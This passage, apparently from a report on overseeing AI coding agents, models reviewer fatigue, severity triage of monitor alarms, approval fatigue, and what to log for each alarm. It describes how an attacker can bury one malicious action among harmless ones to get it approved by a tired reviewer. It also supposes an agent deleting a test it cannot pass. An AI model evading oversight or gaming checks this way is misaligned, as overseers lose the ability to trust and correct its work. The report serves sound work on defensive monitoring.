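$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\,\ell - K)\bigr),$$

where $K$ is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Dangerous actions can now get through because the guard allows them or because a tired reviewer approves them. The table shows the share that gets through at the best rate of escalation and when the reviewer sees everything.

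| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking about 80 of the 125 actions is safer than asking about all of them. An attacker could exploit this by burying one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions for approval, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. If the guard sends 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

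No people took part in the study. Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, and says the result follows from the curve. The only real data are the guard's scores on the 125 actions, and Turan decided which of those actions count as dangerous. The study shows that extra review can do harm if people tire in roughly this way, but a company can't use the table to set its own limit. The capacities also count quick approvals, which are very different from 40-minute reads.

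The result also depends on the order of the queue, which the payment company can easily change. In the model, a dangerous action has a 20% chance of being caught by even the most tired reviewer, but no chance if the guard allows it. Extra reviews do harm only when they tire the reviewer before the dangerous action comes up. If the reviewer sees the highest scores first, the extra low-scoring cases come last and can't make the earlier reviews worse. Sorting is difficult when a live agent is waiting for permission, but the company's runs have already finished, so it can sort them every morning.

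Sorting won't help if too many urgent cases arrive at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one way groups of interacting agents can fail.

### Triage by severity

Alarms also differ in how much harm the problem could do. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, sort alarms into four severity levels adapted from a US military safety standard. A catastrophic failure halts automated processing at once. A critical one needs human review before anyone relies on the result. Staff periodically sample marginal failures, and software handles negligible ones or defers them.

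They tested this on an AI system that audits the accounts of fictional companies. Its 220 runs covered 120 bundles of documents, and 100 of the runs used a bundle altered to contain one error, such as an invoice total that didn't add up. The system was unfinished and had two known defects, one of which was that it treated every document as an invoice.

The monitors raised 10,453 alarms. Triage sent 243 of them, or one in 43, to people and the rest to automatic tracking. But 220 of those 243 came from a monitor that reported missing documents in every run, because the test software had counted hidden system files as documents. The study doesn't establish how many of the other 23 deserved a person's attention.

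The monitors did not detect the deliberate errors. Alarms looked the same whether or not a run contained one, probably because the defects affected every run. In terms of the threshold rule, an alarm did not change the odds of a deliberate error, and no triage policy can make up for that. The study therefore shows that sorting can reduce the number of alarms, but not that it keeps the important ones.

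There is a good case for looking at alarms together. One monitor produced 10,057 alarms, about 46 in every run, and nearly all of them pointed to the invoice defect. Reading them one by one would waste weeks, but an engineer who noticed that they were almost identical from run to run could address nearly all of them with one repair. Boston and colleagues recommend monitoring a new system early for this reason.

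Severity can't replace probability, however. A one-in-a-hundred chance of a duplicated refund may deserve less attention than an even chance of a broken report. In this test, Boston and colleagues routed alarms without using probability, and the severity level depended largely on which monitor had raised the alarm. The threshold rule uses both probability and severity, with severity as part of $B$.

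### Pauses that people override

A company that pauses many sound runs may teach its staff to click "resume" without checking. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this as approval fatigue, in which people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. They also argue that extended use of AI systems weakens the skills that oversight requires. Someone who has let agents write all the code for a year may no longer be able to tell whether a paused run is safe to resume. This position paper draws on other people's research, so a company can't use it to work out how many false pauses its staff will tolerate.

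The objection is strong against a simple policy that pauses every flagged run and asks a person about each one. Staff who resumed every run unread would nearly always be right, and they would soon notice this. The objection is weaker against the tiered policy, because software clears most of the false alarms. Reviewers see 33 runs, of which 15 are faulty, so always clicking "resume" would be wrong nearly half the time. Finding real problems that often should also help keep them attentive.

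It also matters who decides whether to resume. In OpenAI's system for long runs, that is the user, who wants the task finished. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents' users often have to pursue their own goal and oversee the agent at the same time. OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the weeks since it restored access to the model, and that it has been tuning the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It doesn't say how often users resumed a paused session, or how often they were wrong to. The payment company could require a second person to approve any override on code that handles money.

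### Problems that come back

Discarding a run without finding the cause can let the problem return. Suppose an agent deletes a test because the test can't pass on the computer where the agent works. In a fresh run, the agent will encounter the same test on the same computer and may well delete it again.

The company should repeat a task once at most, and have a reviewer read both runs if the second also raises an alarm. The company's monitor misses one faulty run in ten. If the cause lies in the task and every repeat is faulty, a company that keeps repeating until a run raises no alarm will eventually release a faulty run that the monitor missed.

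A second alarm may be strong evidence of a fault. Of the 15 runs that the company repeats each day, 1.6 are faulty on average. Suppose half of those problems recur, and the monitor catches 90% of them and flags its usual 2% of sound repeats. A repeat that raises an alarm is then faulty about 72% of the time. But if the task itself tends to set off the monitor, as refunds did for Mohammadi's judge, false alarms will recur too. If half of the false alarms recur, a repeat that raises an alarm has only about a one in ten chance of being faulty, nearly the same as before the repeat.

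Finding the cause isn't always worth the money either. If a fault appears once a year and a $10 rerun deals with it, an engineer's time would be poorly spent on a day's investigation. For a serious fault, the company should halt first and investigate afterwards, and it needs to keep the run's record when it discards the work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out guidelines for investigating incidents separately from its technical safeguards, so the company still has to investigate after it stops a job.

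Some causes become visible only when many runs are compared. If 5% of all runs touch the refund code but 40% of the runs with confirmed problems do, an engineer has good reason to start there, even without knowing the faulty step in any single run. Somebody still has to look at the pattern and act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows how much time can pass between the first signs and a response.

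### What to record for each alarm

Most of the numbers in the policy start as guesses, but the company can replace them with measurements if it records each alarm.

| What to record | What it helps to correct |
|---|---|
| Score, monitor version and kind of task | The chance that an alarm at each score is true |
| Result of the second check | The check's error rates on flagged runs |
| Each response and when it happened | Delays between an alarm and a halt |
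| Steps and minutes read | The cost of a review |
| Who overrode a pause, and why | Habitual overrides |
| Result of any repeat | How often discarded problems return |
| Location and cause, if anyone found them | The agent's instructions, and any locator the company uses |
| Outcome: problem found, none found, or nobody looked | The odds behind every other decision |

The last entry needs three options because "none found" and "nobody looked" are easy to confuse. The company releases about 170 flagged runs a day unread. If it counts them all as sound, its records will make the second check look perfect. A reviewer could read five of them a day, chosen at random, in a little over three hours. If none of the 150 runs read over 30 days contained a problem, the company could be fairly confident that less than 2% of such runs are faulty, which still allows for about three a day. Confirming the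 expected figure of one a day would take several months of reading.

Turan suggests that the log could also train the guard. Software could adjust the thresholds according to what reviewers always approve or always block, and a model could propose new rules based on cases the guard missed, which people would test before adopting the rules. This is sensible if the approvals are sound, but if they come from tired reviewers, the guard will learn to let more through. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. The company should adjust its thresholds using only runs that somebody has read carefully, and record other approvals in a separate column.

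Confirmed problems are also useful as tests. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new evaluations, and found that improving the model on them led to safer behaviour in real use. Whenever the payment company changes its monitor, it could replay its own confirmed failures to check that the new version still catches them.
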